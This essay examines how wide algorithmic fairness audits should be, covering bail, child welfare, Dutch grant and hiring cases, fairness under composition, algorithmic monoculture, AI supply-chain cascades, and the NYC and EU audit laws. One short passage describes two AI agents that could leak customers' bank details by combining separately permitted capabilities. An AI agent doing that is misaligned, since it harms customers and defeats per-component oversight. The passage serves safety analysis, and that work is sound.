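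Finding more harm is an advantage only if the findings are true. An auditor who tests 20 sectors at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the process treats everyone alike. In a real agency, nobody knows for certain whether the process is fair, so auditors can't count the false alarms. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, avoided this problem by simulating cities in which they had decided beforehand whether the system was fair. Their audit looks for pairs of people with similar merits in which the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse result.

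Outcomes in these cities could cluster by neighbourhood for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets, and by chance a cluster sometimes overlapped with where the protected group lived. An audit meant to flag 5% of fair systems flagged 15.9% of them when it did not account for these clusters. When the auditors used a threshold from another population, the rate rose to as much as 21.0%. Setting a new threshold for each population lowered it to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the share of unfair systems that the audit caught also fell, from 27.4% to 22.4%.

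An auditor who applies the American 0.80 benchmark in Barcelona is also borrowing a threshold, since Spanish and EU law have no equivalent number. Jafta and colleagues tested a different measure, so their error rates do not apply to Barcelona, but a ratio of 0.786 is close enough to 0.80 that the choice of threshold matters.

### Systems audited at two levels

Comparing a single system at two levels is more informative than surveys, and the wider audit does not always find more harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software rates the risk to children whom callers report to the child welfare agency, and workers decide which families to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) calculated that if the tool had decided alone, with every child rated high-risk investigated, the agency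 would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

A narrow audit of the Allegheny tool therefore finds more disparity than a wide one. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool came into use, so the tool apparently made little difference to families. The 17.9-point gap is better understood as a hazard, since it could occur if workers began to accept every rating.

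Stapleton and colleagues also show how much an audit's results can depend on its data, even when the frame stays the same. In their original analysis, investigation rates rose by about 10 percentage points after the agency introduced the tool. That rise disappeared when they used better records from the county and followed its advice on which cases to exclude. The tool, which had at first seemed more accurate than the workers, now seemed slightly less accurate. The main finding, that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's, still held.

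In a Dutch case, widening the audit from the algorithm to the process around it revealed more bias. The education agency DUO gives larger grants to students who live away from their parents, and it used a risk profile to decide whom to check for fraud. The profile, in use from 2012 to 2023, was a simple set of rules that gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, were in vocational education or lived near their parents. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. *DUO CUB*, a study summary by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, reports bias in both the profile and the checking process as a whole. After the profile scored students, staff manually chose whom to check, and their choices reinforced the bias.

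The Dutch case also suggests that better data can reveal more bias without a wider audit. Investigators at first had to guess students' backgrounds, partly from their surnames. When the national statistics office later supplied figures on migration background, the bias was "even more pronounced", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to find the bias without data on students' migration background. Their program used whether the profile rated a student high-risk as its bias measure. It starts with all the students in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which this measure varies most into two. Finally, it uses students it has not used before to test whether the worst-affected cluster differs from everyone else, correcting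 for the number of clusters tested. That cluster contained more students who were in vocational education and lived near their parents, which fitted what the earlier audit had found about migration background.

This method is useful where privacy law keeps such data from auditors. Here, though, the program largely reproduced the profile's own rules, which were already public. Finding out that the rules affected students of non-European descent most still required consulting the statistics office.

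Other findings about DUO did need a wider scope. Privacy-Web's *DUO discrimineerde met risicoscore fraudeaanpak* (2024) reports that the agency had no proper justification for its criteria and never evaluated how well the profile worked. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) criticises the design process and what it calls a harsh enforcement policy. A table of risk scores would not show how severe the penalties are, which matters a great deal to a student whom the profile wrongly flags.

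| System | Narrower frame | Wider frame |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail recommendation | A racial gap of 3.3 points if judges had always followed it | A gap of 9.3 points in actual decisions |
| Allegheny child welfare tool | A racial gap of 17.9 points if the tool had decided alone | A gap of 7.1 points in actual decisions |
| Dutch student grants | Bias in the risk profile | More bias after staff chose whom to check |

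People can add to a tool's bias or offset it, so an auditor who tests only the tool may underestimate or overestimate the harm. This seems a better argument for wide audits than the claim that they always find more harm. Three systems are too few to show which error is more common, especially since researchers may choose to study cases where the two levels give different results.

### Separating the effect of the frame from the effect of the data

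A fair test would vary the audit's frame and how detailed its data is independently. In a system like Barcelona's, that gives four kinds of audit.

| | Platform only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by sex only | A: profiles returned by the search | B: people hired |
| Divided by sex, age, salary and contract | C: profiles returned by the search | D: results at every stage |

If each letter is the number of real harms an audit finds, C − A and D − B measure the effect of finer data, and B − A and D − C measure the effect of the wider frame. Galdón-Clavell compared B with D. Both cover the whole process, so most of the difference between them comes from splitting the data and looking at earlier stages, and A and C remain unknown.

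To fill in all four cells, researchers could build a test version of a hiring service and plant faults in it, such as a ranking rule that penalises career breaks, an instruction to analysts to filter by age, and an import error that deletes older candidates. Several teams would carry out each kind of audit without knowing what the others had found. Every team would need the same number of hours, because a wide audit usually takes longer and the extra time alone could uncover more faults. Some versions of the service should contain no faults, so that the researchers can count false alarms, as Jafta and colleagues did.

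An experiment with planted faults would show which faults each type of audit can find, but not how common those faults are in real agencies. Wide audits are bound to do better if the researchers put most of the faults outside the software. It would be more interesting to learn whether teams with the wide brief miss faults in the ranking that the narrow teams catch, since the wide teams have more to examine in the same time.

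Working out causes in a live system takes a different design. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) sets out a distinction by the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas that helps to define what to measure. *Total discrimination* is the difference in treatment between people who have the same underlying abilities but belong to different groups. *Direct discrimination* is the part that arises at the decision under study. The remainder is *systemic discrimination*, which people bring with them from earlier decisions:

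systemic = total − expected direct.

An auditor can estimate the total only with a measure of ability that the process has not distorted. Barcelona Activa would therefore have to record candidates' skills and experience when they register, before any analyst sees them.

Testing the direct part requires an experiment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers' decisions with and without a risk tool and found that access to the tool reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low risk scores. Barcelona Activa could do something similar by hiding the sex and age filters in a random half of searches and keeping a list of the eligible profiles that each search left out. If the shortlisting gap shrank when the filters were hidden, analysts' use of them would be part of the cause. If eligible women were missing from the returned profiles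 even without the filters, the search terms or the platform's matching could be the cause, and the auditor could rerun the searches with different terms to tell which. Analysts would still see first names on the profiles they reviewed, so the experiment would not remove every clue to a candidate's sex.

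## Whether components that pass separately make a system that passes

Auditors could avoid much of the work of a wide audit by testing each part of a system separately and passing the system if every part passes. This works only if good properties carry over from the parts to the whole. Some properties do. For example, if ten parcels each weigh under 2 kilograms, together they weigh under 20. For several common ways of combining parts, we can also work out what happens to fairness or safety, and sometimes guarantee it. *Unsafe at any AUC* is therefore too sweeping when it argues that safety belongs only to the whole assembled system in its context of use, and that claims about safe components are "merely technical artifice".

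### Ratios along a sequence of stages

Suppose an employer interviews some applicants and then hires some of the people it interviewed.

| | Men | Women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | |
| Interviewed, as a share of applicants | 800 (40%) | 680 (34%) | 0.85 |
| Hired, as a share of those interviewed | 400 (50%) | 289 (42.5%) | 0.85 |
| Hired, as a share of applicants | 400 (20%) | 289 (14.45%) | 0.72 |

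Each stage passes the American benchmark of 0.80, but the whole process fails it. If shares *a* and *b* of the men pass the two stages, and shares *a′* and *b′* of the women, the overall ratio is

a′b′/ab = (a′/a) × (b′/b),

which here is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. The more stages there are, the closer to equal each one has to be. In a process with seven stages, like Barcelona Activa's, each would need a ratio of about 0.97 for the whole to reach 0.80.

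A later stage can also offset an earlier one. A ratio of 0.70 followed by one of 1.20 gives 0.84, so a system can pass even though one of its stages fails. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority. The employer gives minority applicants three times the chance of an interview, so it expects to interview 15 majority and 5 minority applicants. It then favours the majority three to one when it fills two jobs. On average it hires 1.8 people from the majority and 0.2 from the minority, which is 2% of each group. An auditor who saw only one stage would report a strong preference for one group.

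Under the "bottom line" guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), US federal agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine each part of a selection process if the whole has no adverse impact. If the whole does have one, the employer should evaluate the parts, an instruction repeated in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black state employees proceed with a suit over an examination that had kept them from promotion. Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that an appropriate racial balance among the people finally promoted was no defence. This seems right as a matter of individual treatment, because someone who fails a biased examination gains nothing when a colleague who passed it is promoted. An auditor should therefore report the ratio for each stage as well as for the whole.

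The multiplication rule ignores differences in qualifications. Bower and colleagues show that it also holds among qualified people if every stage defines "qualified" the same way. Suppose interviewers want people who can do the job, while the staff who sort applications want a good CV and select 80% of the people who have one for interview, whatever their group. Among people who can do the job, 90% of group A and 60% of group B have a good CV, perhaps because fewer people in group B had help writing one. The employer then interviews 72% of the capable people in group A and 48% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.67. The process therefore treats capable people unequally across groups, even though each stage is fair by its own standard. Interviewers may be unable to correct this later, since they can't hire applicants who were never selected for interview.

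### Fair classifiers in unfair combinations

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a stricter standard called *individual fairness*, which applies to every pair of people. Let D(u, v) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people, *u* and *v*, differ in ways that matter for a particular decision. Let *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ be their chances of a favourable outcome. A decision procedure is individually fair if, for every pair,

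|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v).

Two people who differ by 0.1 can have chances of 60% and 70%, but not 60% and 80%.

Now suppose two advertisers compete for one space on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, so the job advertiser bids to reach each of them with probability 0.8. A grocery company bids for Ana, who has a new baby, with probability 0.6 and for Beth with probability 0.1. That is fair if they differ by at least 0.5 as grocery customers. If the grocery company wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job advertisement are

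Ana: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
Beth: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

Each advertiser is fair on its own, yet two equally qualified people have very different chances of hearing about the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such examples exist for almost any two tasks, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between bids, though they do not prove that fair advertisers always combine unfairly. They also cite field research in which advertising meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because other advertisers wanted the same people.

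If the job advertiser notices that it reaches too few women, bidding more for all women can hide the problem. The advertiser may still lose every new mother to the grocery company but reach enough other women to make the totals for men and women match. It might not be able to detect the gap, since employers often may not collect data on who has children.

Unfairness can also arise when every component makes the same kind of decision. Suppose two colleges each admit one student with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and this gap of 0.49 fairly reflects the difference between the students. Their chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02, so the gap grows to 0.73. With 100 such colleges it would shrink to 0.37, because even the weaker student would probably get in somewhere, but few students apply to 100 colleges.

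Dwork and Ilvento also found conditions under which fairness survives.

| How the decisions combine | What preserves fairness | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers compete for one space | The platform picks one advertiser at random and lets only that one decide | People see fewer advertisements |
| Several colleges consider the same students | The existing colleges are fair as a group and give everyone at least a 50% chance of an offer; any college that joins is fair and does the same | Selective colleges do not qualify |
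| An employer fills a fixed number of places | The employer shuffles the full list of candidates before considering them | The employer has to know how many candidates there are |

The 50% rule works because a gap between two students' chances of admission at one college matters only if the other colleges reject them. If that happens at most half the time, at most half of the gap from the earlier colleges and half of the new college's gap remain, and their sum cannot exceed the permitted difference. For example, if two colleges each admit one student with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the students' chances of getting at least one offer are 0.99 and 0.75, so the gap falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

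The teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* summarizes the general lesson as "Fair + Fair ≠ Fair". As the conditions in the table show, this means only that fair parts do not guarantee a fair whole. The results are hard to use in an audit because someone must first decide how different any two people are for the purpose at hand. Dwork and Ilvento regard this as the main practical barrier to individual fairness.

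### The same applicants at many employers

A jobseeker usually applies to several employers. Each employer's process might pass an audit even if all the employers reject the same people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They describe a common worry that employers who share a screening algorithm will lock some applicants out of the market.

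Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of this effect:

H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' failure rates).

H is the share of people who fail everywhere divided by the product of the separate failure rates, where a failure can be an error or a rejection. If failures are independent, H is 1, and higher values mean that the same people fail repeatedly. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. The product of the failure rates is 0.2³, or 0.008. If all three reject the same two people, H is 0.2/0.008 = 25. If each rejects a different pair, nobody is rejected everywhere and H is 0. An auditor who examined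 one company at a time would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

Toups and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial software. On one set of spoken commands, products from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, so H was about 4.9. Improving one product did little to reduce shared failures. When Amazon updated a tool that judges whether a text is positive or negative, the new version corrected 78 errors that both its rivals also made, but introduced 78 new shared errors.

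Shared software is only one possible cause of shared failures, since some cases are hard for everyone. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists looking at photographs of skin tended to succeed and fail on the same photographs, even more than two AI models did. Relative to chance, however, the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone. The earlier experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues tested sharing more directly. Training models on the same data reliably raised H, but adapting the same *foundation model*, a general model that can serve many purposes, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation.

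The best evidence from real hiring comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records of about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Pymetrics trained its models on game results from each client's current employees. It kept applicants' results for 330 days, so when someone applied for several jobs in a year, different models usually scored the same game results.

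Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation from any model, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. As a rough comparison, if each model had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. In their own calculation, the researchers used each position's actual rejection rate and also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

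It is uncertain how much of this excess comes from sharing a vendor. Separate employers would also tend to reject an applicant who suited none of their jobs, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms and found that repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. But the economists had designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons for employers to agree.

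The researchers had pymetrics run a simulation of 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. This is evidence that the applicants rejected everywhere were not simply unsuitable. They had applied to the wrong places and had no way of knowing it. Applicants choosing from a plausible range of jobs would need 25 applications to reduce the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

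The pymetrics records also show a system that passes overall but fails for some positions. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let auditors merge data from several employers, which would hide such failures. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing every position, though they note that a 2025 executive order has made the future of this area of American law uncertain.

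Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If two firms each want one person and both rank three candidates A, B, C, the first firm hires A and the second hires B, even though the first had turned B down. If the firms ranked the candidates differently, one person would still be left without a job. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm determines the results. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models a hiring market mathematically and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

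This example is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must put more people out of work. The pymetrics study cannot refute it because the study counts recommendations rather than jobs. But the example covers only one round of hiring. If the same three people compete every year and the shared ranking never changes, C loses every time, whereas different rankings might spread the losses among them. Overall welfare could be the same in both cases, so an auditor who cares about long-term exclusion has to follow individuals across employers and over time.

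### Cascades in AI supply chains

Products built on large language models combine parts from several companies in less orderly ways. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use *cascade* to describe how these parts change each other's inputs and build up an effect that no single part would have had. They argue that auditing either the model or the finished application doesn't fully capture such effects.

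One example is a chatbot that offers mental health support to a company's staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software reads all this, classifies it as a crisis and triggers an intervention plan. A language model then writes a reply that would suit someone in crisis. The system files a formal report, and a passing moment of stress becomes a high-priority case.

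An auditor who tested only the language model would probably approve its reply, because the reply was sensible given the model's input. Testing the whole chatbot could reveal that a mild complaint had led to a formal report, but might not show which part to fix. Neumann and Singh therefore make a stronger case about finding causes than about detecting harm. Access to the model's internal workings would not solve the problem, because the fault lies in what other parts passed to it. Like the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed, each supplier sees mainly its own part. The example is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh do not estimate how often cascades cause harm.

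AI agents can also create a danger by combining their capabilities. For example, if one agent can read customers' bank details but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can send emails but cannot see the details, they can leak the details only by working together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves the general point with a deliberately small example, in which a forbidden result requires two capabilities and each agent has one. It also reports that 42.6% of 900 sequences of tool use from public benchmarks included a step with several requirements. This figure does not measure danger, because most such steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight once the traveller has both a price and a visa. Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the method, which gives Spera a commercial reason to stress the problem.

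### Contracts between components

Engineers have long handled such problems with *assume-guarantee reasoning*. They give each component a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. They can then test the components separately, as long as they also check that each guarantee satisfies the next component's assumptions and that the guarantees together meet the system's requirements.

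For the two-stage hiring process, the employer could require a ratio of at least 0.90 at each stage, which ensures at least 0.81 overall. The contract for the interviews would also have to describe the candidates the interviews were tested on. If new screening software sends interviewers a different mix of people, the old ratio may no longer hold, so the employer should test the interviews again.

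Suppose the supplier of the chatbot's crisis detector tested it on single messages and found that it wrongly flagged 1% of them, but the employer sends it ten messages at a time. If the detector raises an alarm whenever any one of them looks like a crisis, and its errors are independent, the false alarm rate per request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. A contract that specified single messages would have exposed the mismatch, and a log of how many messages each request contained would have revealed it on the first day, without an audit of the whole supply chain. Neumann and Singh themselves accept that some components remain separable and that auditors can examine them individually.

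Spera objects that in cases like the two agents, every component meets its contract. That is true, but it means the contracts left out something the system must never do. Spera's method can help supply what is missing. It takes a list of the agents' capabilities and the rules for combining them, and calculates everything the agents could achieve together. It covers only rules that someone has written down, though, and an agent that finds new tools while it works may combine them in ways nobody listed. An operator could limit agents to tools with known contracts, but that would make the agents somewhat less useful.

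Contracts are harder to apply when the parts belong to separate employers. No employer can tell whether the people it rejects have also been rejected everywhere else, and Toups and colleagues point out that none has a reason to act alone. A shared vendor can tell when applicants are rejected by all its clients. Pymetrics, for example, gave each applicant a single ID, so it could have counted how many people got no recommendation from any of its clients. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that government agencies explore using their investigative powers to obtain such records.

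## How wide an audit can be and still give a verdict

Even with good contracts between components, an auditor has to decide when to stop adding components. To audit a coin toss, for example, a statistician can toss the coin several hundred times and count the heads. But Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Making Algorithms Public* that biased coins are hard to make and that unfair tosses usually come from the way someone throws the coin. The statistician can widen the audit to include the thrower, but this takes longer and needs the thrower's cooperation. The statistician could widen it further to ask whether anyone should settle the matter by tossing a coin, but no number of tosses can answer that question.

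A wider audit of an algorithmic system takes in more possible causes of harm, but it usually costs more, more people have to grant access, and the criterion for passing is harder to state. A *verdict* here means a finding that a system meets or fails a stated criterion. Two competent auditors can easily agree on whether women's selection rate is below 80% of men's. They are less likely to agree on whether managers supervised a selection tool properly, and they may have no shared way to decide whether a city should use software to look for welfare fraud at all.

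### Four attempted audits

Geiger and colleagues compare audits of four disputed systems, whose auditors drew the boundary in different places.

| System | What the auditors examined | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis software | Accuracy by sex and skin tone | Whether police should use such software, however accurate |
| COMPAS | Error rates in one county, the questionnaire, criminal records and judges' use of scores | Which measure of fairness to use, and whether to predict crime this way |
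| Pymetrics | Source code and the company's own bias test | Whether the games measure suitability for a job |
| ShotSpotter | Police records of what officers found | How often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire |

The audit of face-analysis software had the narrowest frame and gave the clearest verdict. None of the companies contested the error rates, and Microsoft and IBM promised to improve. Opponents of police surveillance objected instead that police might do more damage with software that worked well. The auditors shared some of this concern and wrote that citizens should have a chance to decide whether anyone uses the technology.

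ProPublica's audit of COMPAS covered more than error rates. Its reporters also criticised the questionnaire, found mistakes in imported criminal records and showed that judges used the scores selectively. The vendor's reply dealt mainly with the error rates, which it could dispute with a figure of its own.

In 2021, the computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues published an audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Pymetrics gave them source code, documentation and internal data, and the two sides negotiated what the audit would cover. The auditors checked that the company's software applied the 80% benchmark correctly, that the models did not use demographic data directly, and that there were safeguards against error and sabotage. The system passed. The auditors did not examine whether the games measure suitability for a job, or how the models treated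 combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. Pymetrics then advertised the result as an independent audit, although its own staff had co-written the paper.

The verdict may well have been right about what it covered. But in the hiring records that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues later obtained, about one position in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. A company can apply a bias test correctly before it deploys a model and still get different results when the model is used on actual applicants.

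ShotSpotter sells police departments a system of microphones that listens for gunfire and estimates its location. The company publicly claims 97% accuracy, but one city's contract guarantees only 80%. It offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code without any data, and the organisation declined, partly because code alone would not settle the question. Testing the system by firing a gun in the street would be extremely dangerous. The MacArthur Justice Center instead reviewed 21 months of police records and found that 86% of responses to alerts ended with no report of a crime. According to a study that ShotSpotter commissioned, someone may have fired a gun even if officers filed no report. This objection is fair, so 86% is not an error rate. The main obstacle to a verdict was lack of access, because ShotSpotter treats its data as a trade secret and outsiders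 cannot easily calculate a better figure.

Geiger and colleagues use the sociologist Bruno Latour's distinction between *matters of fact*, which an investigation can settle, and *matters of concern*, where people disagree about what the question is. On their account, the four audits failed to end the disputes but opened the systems to public argument. They worry that narrow audits can shut down that argument, because people may expect critics to drop their objections once a system has passed. This account describes the four cases well but is less helpful to a regulator, who eventually has to decide whether an employer may keep using a tool.

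### Choosing where to stop

Selbst and colleagues warn that drawing the boundary around everything connected to a tool "would eliminate the benefits of abstraction". They say designers should include at least one technical element and one social one within the boundary, which is also a sensible minimum for auditors. An audit of bail software would then cover the scores and what judges do with them. The social element could instead be an organisation or a regulation, so the auditor still has to justify the choice.

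One way to decide how wide an audit should be is to start from the claim it tests. If a vendor claims that its software ranks men and women equally, the auditor can examine only the ranking, but if an employer claims to interview them equally, the audit also has to cover the recruiters who read the ranking.

In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) go much further, arguing that audits should cover how people, technology and the natural environment affect each other. They object to treating carbon emissions as AI's only environmental impact. Cloud companies can also pollute water, for example, and may do indirect damage by serving oil and gas firms. Rakova and Dobbe want audits to consider effects in particular places and to give people a meaningful way to seek redress.

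Some of these effects, such as energy use and emissions, are easy to measure. They account for most of the few whole-system measures that Rismani and colleagues found, and an auditor could check a company's figures against its electricity bills. Damage to a river is harder to attribute because other factories and farms use the same river. A single verdict on the whole system would also require a way to weigh unlike things against each other, such as a fairer shortlist and a polluted stream. Rakova and Dobbe offer questions for the people involved to discuss, which suits a public inquiry better than a pass-or-fail audit.

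However, a wide audit can end in several verdicts instead of one. Marsh, in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, compares the task to a jigsaw that many people complete together. One piece is the labour behind chatbots. Workers in Kenya labelled violent and abusive text for $1.30 to $2 an hour so that developers could train models to avoid it. Another piece is the use of image generators to make sexualised pictures of real women. Marsh suggests that the EU's supply-chain law may suit the first problem, and that its Digital Services Act or its law on violence against women may suit the second. Each piece could then have its own standard and investigators.

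Someone still has to examine how the parts relate to each other. Labelling may reduce the number of degrading images an image generator produces while harming the labellers, and an auditor who examined only the finished generator would count only the benefit.

### What New York City makes auditors calculate

The law often sets the limits of an audit. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, sets a very narrow scope. It applies to *automated employment decision tools*, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the agency that enforces the law, employers may use such a tool only if they ensure it has had a bias audit and give the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and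 the employer must post a summary online.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one to get an *impact ratio*, a version of the disparate impact ratio.

If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a disparity if the employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or about 0.33. The audit would be correct under the law but miss the disparity that mattered to applicants.

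The law also sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.33 and continue to use the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The required audit does not cover age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

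In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) show how much this freedom matters. They collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used *test data*, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In some cases the auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With enough random scores, groups will get roughly equal results however the tool treats real people.

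Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Several companies posted audits of products from the vendor HireVue, and many of the figures were identical across these audits, so readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer whose website they were on.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference they could make. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *a* applicants known to be women, and *x* applicants did not state their sex. If all *x* were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate was s/(a + x). If it selected them all, the rate was (s + x)/(a + x). The true rate lies between the two:

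s/(a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x).

For example, suppose a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and 200 applicants did not state their sex. The audit would report an impact ratio of 0.90. If all 200 were women, the men's selection rate would stay at 50%, and the women's would be between 450/1,200 and 650/1,200, depending on how many of the 200 were selected. The ratio could then be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.08. In the real audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption, and 28% could have been if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else.

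### Who decides whether a tool is covered

A tool counts as an automated employment decision tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms with identical software can have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the output. Whether the law requires an audit depends on how people use the tool, but the audit need not examine that use.

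In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in late 2023, as a jobseeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some did not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs were exempt. Outsiders therefore cannot tell compliance from non-compliance, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

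An employer may also have good reason to keep a bad result private. A low ratio on a public website could help an applicant who sues, and damages could exceed the city's fines, which are at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of their audits. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Wright's reports contained about 30 ratios each. At a rate of nine in 386, randomly spread low ratios would appear in about half of reports that size. Gerchick's later sample was also much larger.

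Regulators can miss potential problems even in a narrow audit, which should be easy to check. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The city's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Enforcement also depended on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

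The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. By November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which had a new commissioner and more money. Better enforcement would catch missing and faulty audits, but it would not extend the audits to recruiters.

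### Company-wide duties in the European Union

EU law requires audits with a much wider scope. In *Algorithmic Auditing*, Goodman and Trehu (2023) cite the Digital Services Act as a notable example of the new laws that require audits. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met a list of legal duties, including a duty to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as effects on elections, children and public health.

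The law makes a verdict possible on such a large subject by having the auditor judge the company's conduct. The auditor must decide whether the company assessed the risk and took measures that were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard auditors may well interpret differently. They do not have to calculate how much a platform harmed an election. A company could therefore receive a positive opinion and still contribute to serious harm if it considered the danger carefully but judged it wrongly.

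The EU's AI Act will instead require vendors of *high-risk* systems, which include most tools for screening job applicants, to have a quality management system. They will have to document how they design and test their products, manage data, monitor products after sale, report serious incidents and assign responsibility to staff. These duties were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026, but as of December 2026 the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

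| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Employers and employment agencies | Very large platforms and search engines | Vendors |
| What the examination covers | Selection or scoring rates by race and sex | The company's legal duties, including risk assessment | The product's compliance and the vendor's quality management |
| Who carries it out | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | The vendor itself |
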